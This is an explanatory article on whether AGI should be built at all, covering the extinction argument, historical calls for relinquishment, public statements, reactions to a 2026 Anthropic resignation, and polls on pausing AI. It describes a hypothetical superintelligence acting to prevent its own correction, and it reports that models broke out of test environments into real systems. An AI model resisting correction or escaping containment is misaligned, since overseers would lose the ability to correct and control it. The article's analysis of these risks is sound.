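# Should AGI be built at all? The public's question about AI extinction risk and the replies of people in the field

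## What does it mean to ask whether AGI should be built at all?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as a capable human. There is no official definition, and pollsters often write their own. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, sets a higher bar in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which defines AGI as systems competitive with "humanity's best at almost any task". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some companies pursue it openly. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, wrote in June 2025 that "before anything else, we are a superintelligence research company", one of many remarks by people in the industry that the campaign group ControlAI has collected.

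Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. Many surveys also count permanent and severe disempowerment, in which people survive but no longer make any important decisions, so two estimates of "extinction risk" may measure different things. In September 2025, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", without specifying extinction. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers or users intend.

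The argument that AI could kill everyone starts from alignment, the problem of giving an AI system the goals its developers intend. Engineers train modern AI systems on large amounts of data instead of writing them rule by rule, and they understand little of what forms inside. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, said, "We don't make them. We grow them." Developers therefore cannot inspect a system to confirm that it has the intended goals. A wrong goal in a weak system does limited damage, because people notice and retrain it. A system far more capable than people could foresee the correction and act to prevent it, since nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no interference. It could kill people without hating them, because they might simply be "in the way or irrelevant to whatever alien goal it has", as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson put it. Eliezer Yudkowsky,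 co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that engineers could not fix the system after it failed, as they usually do, because the first serious failure would leave nobody alive.

Critics dispute most of these steps, especially the claims that machines will soon become that capable and that training will go that wrong. Some people building these systems still consider the conclusion a real possibility. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In October 2025, an interviewer asked him whether he still thought so, and he said yes.

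### Whether to build it, and how

Researchers and company leaders have mostly asked how to build AGI safely, which assumes that it will be built. Outsiders who hear the argument often ask whether it should be built at all. Nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence. People asking how to build AGI safely see this as a reason to fund alignment research, while people asking whether to build it want to know why construction continues in the meantime.

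Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, recalls an example of the first attitude. He remembers hearing at the company that "we need to sell the public on AGI", or people would be angry and not let the company build it; Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. This is one man's memory of office talk and may not reflect company policy. Some company leaders do address the question. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in April 2024: "Until we can prove unequivocally that it is [safe], we shouldn't be inventing it."

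Suleyman's sentence joins the two questions by making permission to build depend on knowing how. Much of the debate falls between those questions, and its positions can be sorted into four degrees of restraint. The mildest is regulation, which lets development continue under rules such as outside audits and liability for harm. A stricter option is to slow down, for example through an agreement among developers to limit how fast the computing power used for new models grows, an idea OpenAI itself suggested in early 2023. A conditional pause stops the work until developers meet a stated condition, such as proof of safety. A permanent ban stops it with no condition for resuming.

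The boundaries are not always firm. A pause amounts to a ban if nobody can meet the condition for ending it. Mowshowitz, who favours restraint, doubts that anyone could "prove" a superintelligence safe and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. A restriction's breadth also matters as much as its strictness, since a permanent ban on one dangerous design might burden developers less than a six-month halt to all training.

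### Three groups of insiders

The public usually hears warnings about AI as the view of "experts" or "insiders", which can mean company leaders, AI researchers in general, or safety researchers, whose job is to study and reduce the danger. Company leaders could order a halt, but they also have investors and a product to sell. Most AI researchers do not work on catastrophic risk, so a survey of them mostly measures the opinions of people who don't specialize in it. Safety researchers have studied the danger most closely, but many entered the field because they already took it seriously, and some are paid by the companies they worry about.

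Published lists blur these distinctions. The signature page of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, under "AI Scientists", and Altman under "Other Notable Figures", though all three run companies. ControlAI puts Yudkowsky, who expects an unaligned superintelligence to kill everybody and wants to prevent that, under the same heading as Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner who said in 2023 that people should "prepare for, but not fear, the inevitable succession from humanity to AI". An average of the views under that heading would describe neither man's position. ControlAI also selects its quotations to alarm readers, so the collection is good evidence of what particular people said but not of how many agree with them.

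### Weizenbaum and Joy

The question of whether to build AI is older than the fear that it could cause extinction. Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, published *Computer Power and Human Reason* in 1976. RAND's *A Computer and Its Man*, a review of the book, describes its purpose as showing that computers ought not to engage in certain activities and that scientists ought not to do certain kinds of research. John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI laboratory, attacked the book. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum rejected most of McCarthy's summary but agreed that it was "genuinely a main point of the book" that there are tasks computers should not be programmed to do.

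He based this on the view that a computer learns from a different life than a person does, so its intelligence must stay alien to some human affairs. He still saw "no way to put a bound on the degree of intelligence" a computer could in principle reach. SSRC's summary of the book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, adds a distinction between deciding, which is computation, and choosing, which takes judgment and so belongs to people. The test case was psychotherapy, where McCarthy could see no objection to a computer therapist that cured its patients. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and that a machine's patients would learn to regard themselves as objects. The book offended people in the field. Ben (1976), a member of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* that there were important concerns behind its "harsh and sometimes shrill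 accusations" against AI researchers.

Weizenbaum's objection, unlike the extinction argument, would still apply if alignment were solved. He would have considered a machine therapist wrong even if it were perfectly obedient.

Extinction became a prominent concern in April 2000, when Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the future doesn't need us* in the magazine *Wired*. Joy (2000) grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) because the products of all three could copy themselves, whereas a bomb goes off only once. He thought intelligent robots were possible by 2030, and he cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction from all causes at 30% or more. Joy rejected escape into space and defensive shields as solutions. The remaining option was what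 he called relinquishment: "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous", by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

Joy's model was the abandonment of biological weapons. The United States gave up developing them unilaterally because it reasoned that they took enormous effort to create but others could then copy them easily, and the treaty of 1972 followed. Joy admitted that his own case was harder. Inspectors can measure the radioactivity from nuclear tests, and weapons work can stay inside national laboratories. Companies would develop robots and nanotechnology for ordinary markets, which would make it harder to tell forbidden work from legitimate work and so to verify that anyone had stopped. He called verification a difficult problem "but not an unsolvable" one, and wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, even at the expense of some privacy and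 trade secrecy.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose conversation with Joy had first prompted Joy's worry, shared his fear and disagreed with him mainly about how much technology to give up. In *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000), he argued that giving up whole fields would deny treatment to the sick, ruin any economy that tried it, and push the work underground to "less responsible practitioners". He accepted only "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against building devices that can replicate in a natural environment.

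The Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), by the philosopher Max More, was more hostile to relinquishment. He put the chance of worldwide relinquishment at "practically zero" and argued that a partial version would disarm responsible developers while leaving the technology to the hateful and the authoritarian. This is an early form of the race argument, the claim that if one developer or country holds back, a less careful one will build the technology anyway. More also made a claim that most later opponents of restraint do not make, that relinquishment might not be the most ethical choice even if it improved humanity's odds of survival, because mere survival is not enough. In remarks preserved in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, the MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos doubted that people could pick in advance which technologies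 to forgo, since they cannot agree even in hindsight whether cars have been good for society.

Brown and Duguid (2000) argued in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* that Joy had overlooked society's role in shaping technology. Futurists of the 1950s had expected a nuclear plant in every home, but protesters, regulators and frightened neighbours of Chernobyl and Three Mile Island slowed the industry "to a crawl". Consumer boycotts were doing the same to genetically modified food. Brown and Duguid meant these examples to reassure, but they are also evidence that public opposition can hold back a profitable technology if somebody raises the alarm, which they thanked Joy for doing. Their other reassurance, that robots could not learn in any significant way and that worry about them was premature, has not held up well.

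### What three public statements asked for

In March 2023, a large group of scientists described AI systems as "becoming human-competitive at general tasks" in an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its one-sentence statement that May. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement on superintelligence, which Hardin (2026) reproduces in full in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*.

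| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should stop | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model | Nothing | Development of superintelligence |
| Until when | At least six months | No halt to end | Broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in |
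| Who would act | AI companies; governments if the companies did not act quickly | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Absent from the list of prominent signatories | All three signed | Absent from the signatories whom FLI's announcement names |

The pause letter stated the public's question plainly: "Should we develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us?" Its signatories, 27,565 of them by early May 2023, held that unelected technology leaders must not settle the matter. But they asked companies only to spend the six-month pause writing shared safety rules under outside audit, after which work would presumably resume. In its FAQs, FLI conceded that the wider reforms it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", so the pause was too short for its own purpose. The letter and the FAQs also cited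 precedents with different implications. The letter cited human cloning, while the FAQs cited the Asilomar conference of 1975. Asilomar is a model for a conditional pause and offers little support for a ban, because scientists there agreed on rules for resuming the recombinant DNA experiments they had halted.

Two months later the extinction statement called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to become a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no law or limit on development. According to its preamble, the aim was to open up discussion and show how many experts shared the worry. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could sign it and go on building, because someone who thinks the best way to reduce the risk is to build AGI carefully, ahead of others, can endorse every word. A signature therefore shows that someone took the danger seriously in 2023, but not whether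 they wanted anyone to stop building AGI. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, while leaders from Meta did not.

The superintelligence statement of October 2025 has the strongest wording, "a prohibition", but its two conditions make it a conditional pause. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed all three texts, said, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." Transformer nevertheless used "ban" in its headline, *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, while Nation Thailand used both "halt" and "pause" in *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025).

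The policy analyst Dean Ball objected to the condition "until proven safe", because he could not see how the research needed to establish safety would proceed under such a rule. He said he would have kept quiet had the text read "we shouldn't do this ever". He also feared that enforcement would require a global body with unchecked power. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour", and Ball answered that child labour is far easier to police. Mowshowitz, who reports the exchange, reads the statement as forbidding only work with a substantial chance of directly producing a superintelligence, and as leaving ordinary AI alone. On that reading much safety research could continue, but the text does not specify where the line falls, and Ball's objection applies again as systems approach it. *The Pro-Human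 AI Declaration* (2026) instead rules out particular designs, namely systems that can replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown, an approach that resembles Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment.

Neither of the two 2023 texts made public buy-in a condition. More than 800 public figures had signed at the launch, from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and the Future of Life Institute has since counted 134,015 signatures. Signatures don't measure national opinion, though, and nobody has specified what share of the public, in which countries, would count as strong support.

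## How do people react when they hear that AI's builders fear extinction?

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers spoke carefully to the press but admitted their fear in private.

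Researchers had left AI companies with warnings before, but this time colleagues who were staying agreed in public. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next morning that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, had replied that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", Hubinger wrote. He put the chance above 10% within the next decade, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Samuel Marks, who leads another of the company's safety teams, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could come in the next few years, though *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) notes that he was posting in a personal capacity. By 13 September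 Dario Amodei had replied too. According to the personal blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), he said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and published a plan to keep building.

These four men, who come from all three groups of insiders, agreed about the danger but not about what to do. Coxon wanted the companies to coordinate, and Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he suggested even a temporary pause on improving models might be necessary.

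Their claims deserve some caution. Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate, and *Výzkumník opustil Anthropic i celý obor AI*, a Czech report from Computertrends, adds that he considered the risk from current models low. He worried about a superintelligence that might emerge once AI systems improve themselves. Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", but this is only his impression of his colleagues.

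### The public replies

Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, described an online panic and put the public's question this way: "Why are we racing toward a technology its own builders believe could destroy us?" In the thread, Coxon had already called "why are they still building it?" a common reaction. He answered that many people at OpenAI have not taken in what is at stake, while people at Anthropic have but believe nobody else would act responsibly. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* carries the thread in Turkish, and Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* carries it in Croatian.

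Nobody knows how many people asked that question. The first post had 169 million views by 13 September, by paddo's count. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. But one person can account for several views, and a viewer may have agreed with the post, ridiculed it or scrolled past it. The Axios account of the public mood is a reporter's judgement and is not based on a poll.

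Other people thought the warning was marketing. Axios reported that many observers saw Hubinger's post as either a communications blunder or "fear marketing". Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public weeks later, at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. On the marketing view, investors who hear that a product could end the world will conclude that it must be very powerful and want to invest. Another version holds that large AI companies want frightened governments to write strict rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

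Coxon had written in his thread that "this is not a marketing stunt". He then offered some evidence, which Axios published in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. Anthropic employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and he left after four, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still held equity in OpenAI, and talk of world-ending power might raise the value of that too, though accusing OpenAI of irresponsibility would be an unlikely way to raise it.

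His sacrifice is weak evidence about the motives of Hubinger and Marks, who still work for Anthropic. What they wrote is better evidence. A company trying to impress investors has no obvious reason to have its alignment lead announce that it lacks a plan for controlling its most important future product. Marketing is therefore a weaker explanation for Hubinger's post than for a chief executive's vague remark about the awesome power of AI. Hubinger could still be sincere but wrong about the size of the danger, and Computertrends points out that many researchers put the risk of extinction much lower than he does, or at zero.

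### A sceptic who wants the companies to stop

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who had been trying to give up arguing against AI hype, wrote the essay *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* the day after Coxon's resignation. He doubts that agents built on large language models (LLMs, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots) can become superintelligent on their own, but he still concludes that Anthropic and OpenAI should stop building the systems that frighten their own staff.

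Newport reaches this view by narrowing the danger to certain AI agents. He describes an agent as an ordinary program that repeatedly sends an LLM its goal and current situation, then carries out the action the LLM suggests. Millions of programmers use such agents every day without alarm. The hazardous ones, he argues, combine four features: hacking tools, an LLM stripped of its guardrails, few or no checks on what the program may execute, and long runs without human supervision, sometimes lasting days. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, and Newport thinks agents of this kind were responsible.

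He writes that the companies could stop working on these agents "with essentially zero impact on their projected revenue" because most customers don't want them, but he gives no figures. His argument doesn't depend on superintelligence, because an unpredictable program with powerful tools can do great harm without it. He compares the newest agents to horses with mounted Gatling guns, let loose in Times Square. He supports a call by Gary Marcus, another critic of the industry, for a boycott of both companies' consumer products, and suggests that Congress should act next.

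Unusually, Newport treats the builders' fear as an admission of recklessness, even though he thinks they are mistaken that extinction is likely. If people believe they are making a weapon they may be unable to control, and they carry on, he considers their conduct unacceptable whether or not the weapon works. A reader can accept this argument for stopping without settling on a probability of doom, which may help explain why a warning can move people who don't find it credible.

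Newport overstates his case in places. He writes that the Anthropic employees "declared that they have no interest in stopping", but neither of the posts he quotes contains such a declaration, and Marks blamed commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Newport also assumes that Hubinger was talking about the summer's hacking agents, though Hubinger rated the risk from current models as low. Newport seems to have replaced the danger Hubinger described with one that Newport finds easier to believe in.

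His target is also much narrower than AGI. His four features concern how a company equips and supervises an agent, so a company could satisfy him on all four while training ever more powerful LLMs. His proposal is closer to Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment than to a halt.

Most readers who commented on the essay were angry, suspicious or resigned. One did not remember humanity "voting and asking for our species to be erased", and wondered whether somebody could just unplug AI. Another felt powerless and asked how individuals could mobilise. A third thought boycotts and regulation were both unrealistic and expected some kind of disaster first. One reader suspected developers of letting the fear grow for their own benefit but also complained that they were not even trying to rein the technology in, so people who suspect a marketing motive may still want restraint.

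There were about 25 comments, all from people who follow Newport, read the piece and felt strongly enough to write. People with strong feelings are more likely to comment, and this self-selection can make the views of a few look like the public mood. Comments like these are good evidence that a reaction exists and of the reasoning behind it, but they cannot show how common it is.

### A columnist and the developers

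Outsiders were asking the question well before Coxon's posts. In *This Changes Everything*, a *New York Times* column from the month of the pause letter, Ezra Klein (2023) described his conversations with AI developers since moving to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2018. He had read a 2022 survey in which the median AI expert gave a 10% chance that humans would fail to control advanced AI, causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Klein found this hard to fathom and asked readers whether they would work on a technology with such odds. He often asked developers: "If you think calamity so possible, why do this at all?"

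Klein writes that AI's builders gave him various answers, but after he pressed them a few times, many said they felt a responsibility to bring a new form of intelligence into the world. To him, this sounded like the AI's point of view. His own response was often that "these people are nuts".

Klein concluded that humanity must either adapt much faster or make a collective, enforceable decision to slow AI down, and that even both might not be enough. He did not demand that AI's builders stop. A few months later, on the podcast of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he suggested that Congress could slow AI down by requiring companies to explain how their systems reach their outputs. He thought this might make the major systems "null and void right now", because nobody yet knew how to give such explanations. Although Klein presented the requirement as a way to slow AI down, in practice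 it would be a conditional pause, lasting until companies could interpret their systems.

His column is rare first-hand testimony from someone who repeatedly asked the question in person. But he names none of the developers who answered, and he gives no count beyond "many — not all." The survey figure also needs care. It came from AI researchers in general, and Nolan notes that the typical answer to another question in the same survey, about AI advances causing extinction or a similar outcome, was 5%.

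### Briefing legislators

Between late 2024 and May 2025, Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, briefed members of the UK's national and devolved parliaments on AI developers' warning about extinction. Most of them had never heard it. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes these briefings. She estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using a chatbot.

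She learned not to open her briefings to legislators with the claim that AI could cause extinction, because they would ask how and had little reason to take a campaigner's word for it. Instead she showed them the 2023 extinction statement and let them read the list of signatories. Some were surprised, even uncomfortable, to see that people building the technology had signed it. Her briefings are unusually relevant here because the legislators were reacting to the builders' fear before they had heard much of the argument behind it.

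Several of them resisted. Some said that chief executives were hyping AI to attract investment, a suspicion Hubinger also met. García Martínez calls this a fair concern but points to scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about the risks, and to employees who gave up valuable shares to do so. Others thought regulation was hopeless because governments had not even managed to get suicide videos removed from the internet. One parliamentarian was confident that if a company's system posed an unacceptable risk, "the board will stop it". That person evidently shared the public's intuition that nobody should build such a system, but assumed that someone responsible was already preventing it.

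ControlAI asked each lawmaker it briefed to sign a statement. In a later post, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recalls that parliamentary staff and MPs had warned that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". One in three signed in the first round. By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings and the campaign had over 100 supporters. On the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author put the total at 125 by 5 May, about 8.9% of all UK parliamentarians, and calculated that roughly 48.5% of those who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. In July, Fortune (2026) reported more than 125 supporters.

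The statement repeats the builders' warning, describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. It doesn't call for a halt, and although some signatories back a prohibition, signing doesn't commit anyone to one. ControlAI has since begun arguing for a prohibition, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill, drafted by the group, to prevent the development of superintelligence. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, notes that private members' bills like his very rarely become law.

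All these figures come from the campaign or people close to it. The Forum post's co-authors belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they declare the conflict of interest. Self-selection matters again, since legislators who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email. García Martínez also notes that politicians are polite and rarely tell a visitor that an idea is stupid, so she puts more weight on signatures than on compliments. Even a sympathetic listener could be unsure how to help, and one parliamentarian stopped her halfway through to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?"

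### Two live audiences

Unlike these accounts, a survey at Harvard on 11 March 2026 measured what people thought before they heard the warning. The audience answered the same questions before and after a talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments such as that models trained on human writing might be easier to align. The audience then asked questions for about 13 minutes. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched both sets of answers for 89 of the roughly 180 people present.

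For the main question, respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Kestin and Soares also report that the median rose from 50% to 70%. That increase looks much larger, but the median could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. Most people (61%) gave the same answer both times, while twenty-nine people raised their estimate and six lowered it.

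| Prior exposure to the argument | Respondents | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Mean change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The table omits the one respondent who had heard nothing about the subject. The groups arrived with similar estimates, so the newcomers probably changed theirs because of the arguments they heard that evening or social pressure to agree with the speaker, rather than because they were catching up with better-informed people. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that pressure, though the anonymous format would have reduced it.

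These groups are small. The 60% is nine people, and the decline among experts comes from two people and could easily be chance. The paper suggests that experts were better able to weigh the counterarguments, but it is at least as plausible that most had made up their minds long ago. Respondents also rated their own expertise, and only after the event.

The audience was heavily self-selected. They chose to spend an evening on a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title, and their average estimate was already 50.5% before Soares spoke. AI researchers who answered nearly the same question in a 2023 survey gave a mean estimate of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The Harvard figures are therefore almost useless for estimating the level of public concern. The change in estimates after the talk is more informative, but people who come to hear an argument may also be easier to persuade than people who stay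 at home. The word "unimpeded" in the question probably raised the estimates as well, because respondents had to set aside any regulation that might reduce the danger. Soares was also both the speaker whose effect the survey measured and a co-author of the analysis.

The survey also did not ask whether anyone should build AGI. The closest question used the exact words of the 2023 statement to ask whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, but this does not show that respondents opposed building AGI, since Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who lead companies trying to build it, signed the same statement.

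A debate between opposing experts had gone differently three years earlier. On 22 June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, asked an audience to vote on whether "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for the resolution against Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. About two-thirds of the audience agreed with the resolution beforehand. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a swing of three points against it, which made LeCun and Mitchell the winners, although most voters still agreed with the resolution.

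In a summary of press coverage, Munk Debates (2023) described this swing as only 3% of the audience changing their opinions, but a net swing doesn't show how many people changed their minds. If 20% of the audience had switched to "no" and 17% to "yes", the swing would also have been three points. Kestin and Soares could count movement in both directions because they matched each person's answers. The Munk organisers also had trouble with the voting system at the end and collected the final votes by email, so a small difference may reflect who replied.

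The scoring method also favoured the sceptics, LeCun and Mitchell, who started with the support of about a third of the audience. On the economics site Econlib, a debater who had just won a vote scored this way called the method "deeply flawed", because a side that starts with few supporters has many people to win over and few to lose.

The warning may persuade newcomers when one advocate presents it and be less persuasive when scientists of equal standing dismiss it. But the two events also differed in their audiences and questions, and AI had advanced a great deal between them. The Munk resolution, like the Harvard survey, was only about the danger.

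## How many people want AGI stopped, paused or slowed?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and far more would welcome a slowdown than object to one. When pollsters asked people in six Western countries to choose between pausing AI development and continuing it, about half chose the pause. A permanent ban has much less support. In autumn 2025, 30% of American adults thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Unlike the audiences at Harvard and the Munk Debates, the people in these polls had not chosen to attend an event about AI, and the pollsters asked them about slowing or stopping AI as well as about its dangers.

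The 30% comes from a survey of 2,000 adults that the firm Bryson Gillette ran for the Future of Life Institute shortly before the institute published its superintelligence statement. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) defines "expert-level AI", which is close to AGI, as autonomous systems that match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. It defines "superhuman AI", or superintelligence, as systems that significantly exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. For each kind, respondents chose a position ranging from never developing it to developing it as quickly as possible. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) summarises the results.

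In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, asked likely voters to choose between competing policies, and it published their answers in AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Five more polls followed in September, the month Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic:

- Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked about a bill that two members of Congress were planning to introduce. It released the result on 9 September, according to the news site Common Dreams.
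- Public First questioned people in six countries for Politico. The Ukrainian outlet Irtafax (2026) describes the design of this poll, and the Romanian broadcaster Digi24 describes its questions.
- YouGov ran the poll behind CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).
- Ipsos ran one for Reuters, whose story appears as The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.
- AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, finished last. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, gives its results.

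The table starts with the strictest option. All the samples are American except Public First's.

| Option offered (pollsters' words in quotation marks) | Result | Pollster and sponsor | Date | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop AI completely | Very few | YouGov for CBS News | 16–18 Sept 2026 | 2,051 adults |
| "Never" develop superhuman AI | 30% | Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute | 29 Sept–5 Oct 2025 | 2,000 adults |
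| "Never" develop expert-level AI | 17% | Same survey | Same | Same |
| Ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI temporarily | 68% support, 25% oppose | Data for Progress | Published 9 Sept 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters |
| No superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable | About 34% | Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute | 29 Sept–5 Oct 2025 | 2,000 adults |
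| No expert-level AI until it is proven safe and controllable | 40% | Same survey | Same | Same |
| "Immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% support | Same survey | Same | Same |
| Ban systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe | 63% against no regulation (17%); 21% against mandatory standards (66%) | AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters |
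| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can demonstrate control | 82% agree, 8% disagree | Same survey | Same | Same |
| AI is good enough now, so pause development to reduce risks | 45–51%, against 31–40% for continuing to gain "significant benefits" | Public First for Politico | 13–15 Sept 2026 | Over 2,000 adults in each of six countries |
| Slow AI down but do not stop it | Most | YouGov for CBS News | 16–18 Sept 2026 | 2,051 adults |
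| Slowing AI development would be a good thing | 55% good, 13% bad | Ipsos for Reuters | Four days to 20 Sept 2026 | 1,277 adults |
| AI is developing "too fast" | 64%, against 8% "too slow" | AP-NORC | 24–28 Sept 2026 | 2,140 adults |

### Permanent bans and conditional pauses

Of these pollsters, only Bryson Gillette offered people both a permanent ban on AGI or superintelligence and a conditional pause. For expert-level AI, 17% wanted a permanent ban, while 40% wanted to wait until it was proven safe and controllable. For superhuman AI, the Future of Life Institute reports a combined 64%, so about 34% chose the pause and 30% the ban. The pause was much more popular than the ban for expert-level AI but only slightly more popular for superhuman AI. Only 16% wanted companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes or faster.

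The combined 64% is useful to a government deciding whether to allow superintelligence today, because both groups would refuse. They would disagree once a developer had good evidence of safety. The survey doesn't establish how much evidence the 34% would need. Some may have imagined something like a drug trial, which a company could pass in a few years, and others a standard that no superintelligence could meet. For both kinds of AI, respondents most trusted international scientific organisations to decide, ahead of government regulators. The companies building the technology came fourth.

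The 68% support that Data for Progress found was for a bill with two measures, so it does not measure support for a permanent ban alone. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had established safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders. Voters had to judge both measures together, and someone who wanted the pause but had doubts about the ban might well have said yes. Common Dreams describes the bill's target as AI that can surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut it down. If voters heard that description, they were judging AI that is hard to control, which is easier to oppose than AI that is only very intelligent.

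Coxon's warning cannot explain the 68%, because he posted it only the evening before Data for Progress released the figure.

In its charts, the AI Policy Institute labels one poll option "an outright ban", but the option is a conditional pause that would end once research proved the new systems safe. A reader who saw only the chart could conclude that 63% of voters wanted to ban more powerful AI permanently, which the institute never asked them.

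### What people could choose instead

YouGov and Public First polled Americans within days of each other and got results that seem to conflict. YouGov found that most people wanted AI slowed down and very few wanted it stopped completely, while Public First found about half in favour of a pause. But YouGov offered a slowdown as an answer, and Public First offered only pausing and continuing. People in Public First's poll who wanted AI to advance more slowly had to pick one of those two or decline to answer, and many probably picked the pause. "Stopped completely" also sounds more final than "paused", so some people could consistently have supported Public First's pause and rejected YouGov's stop.

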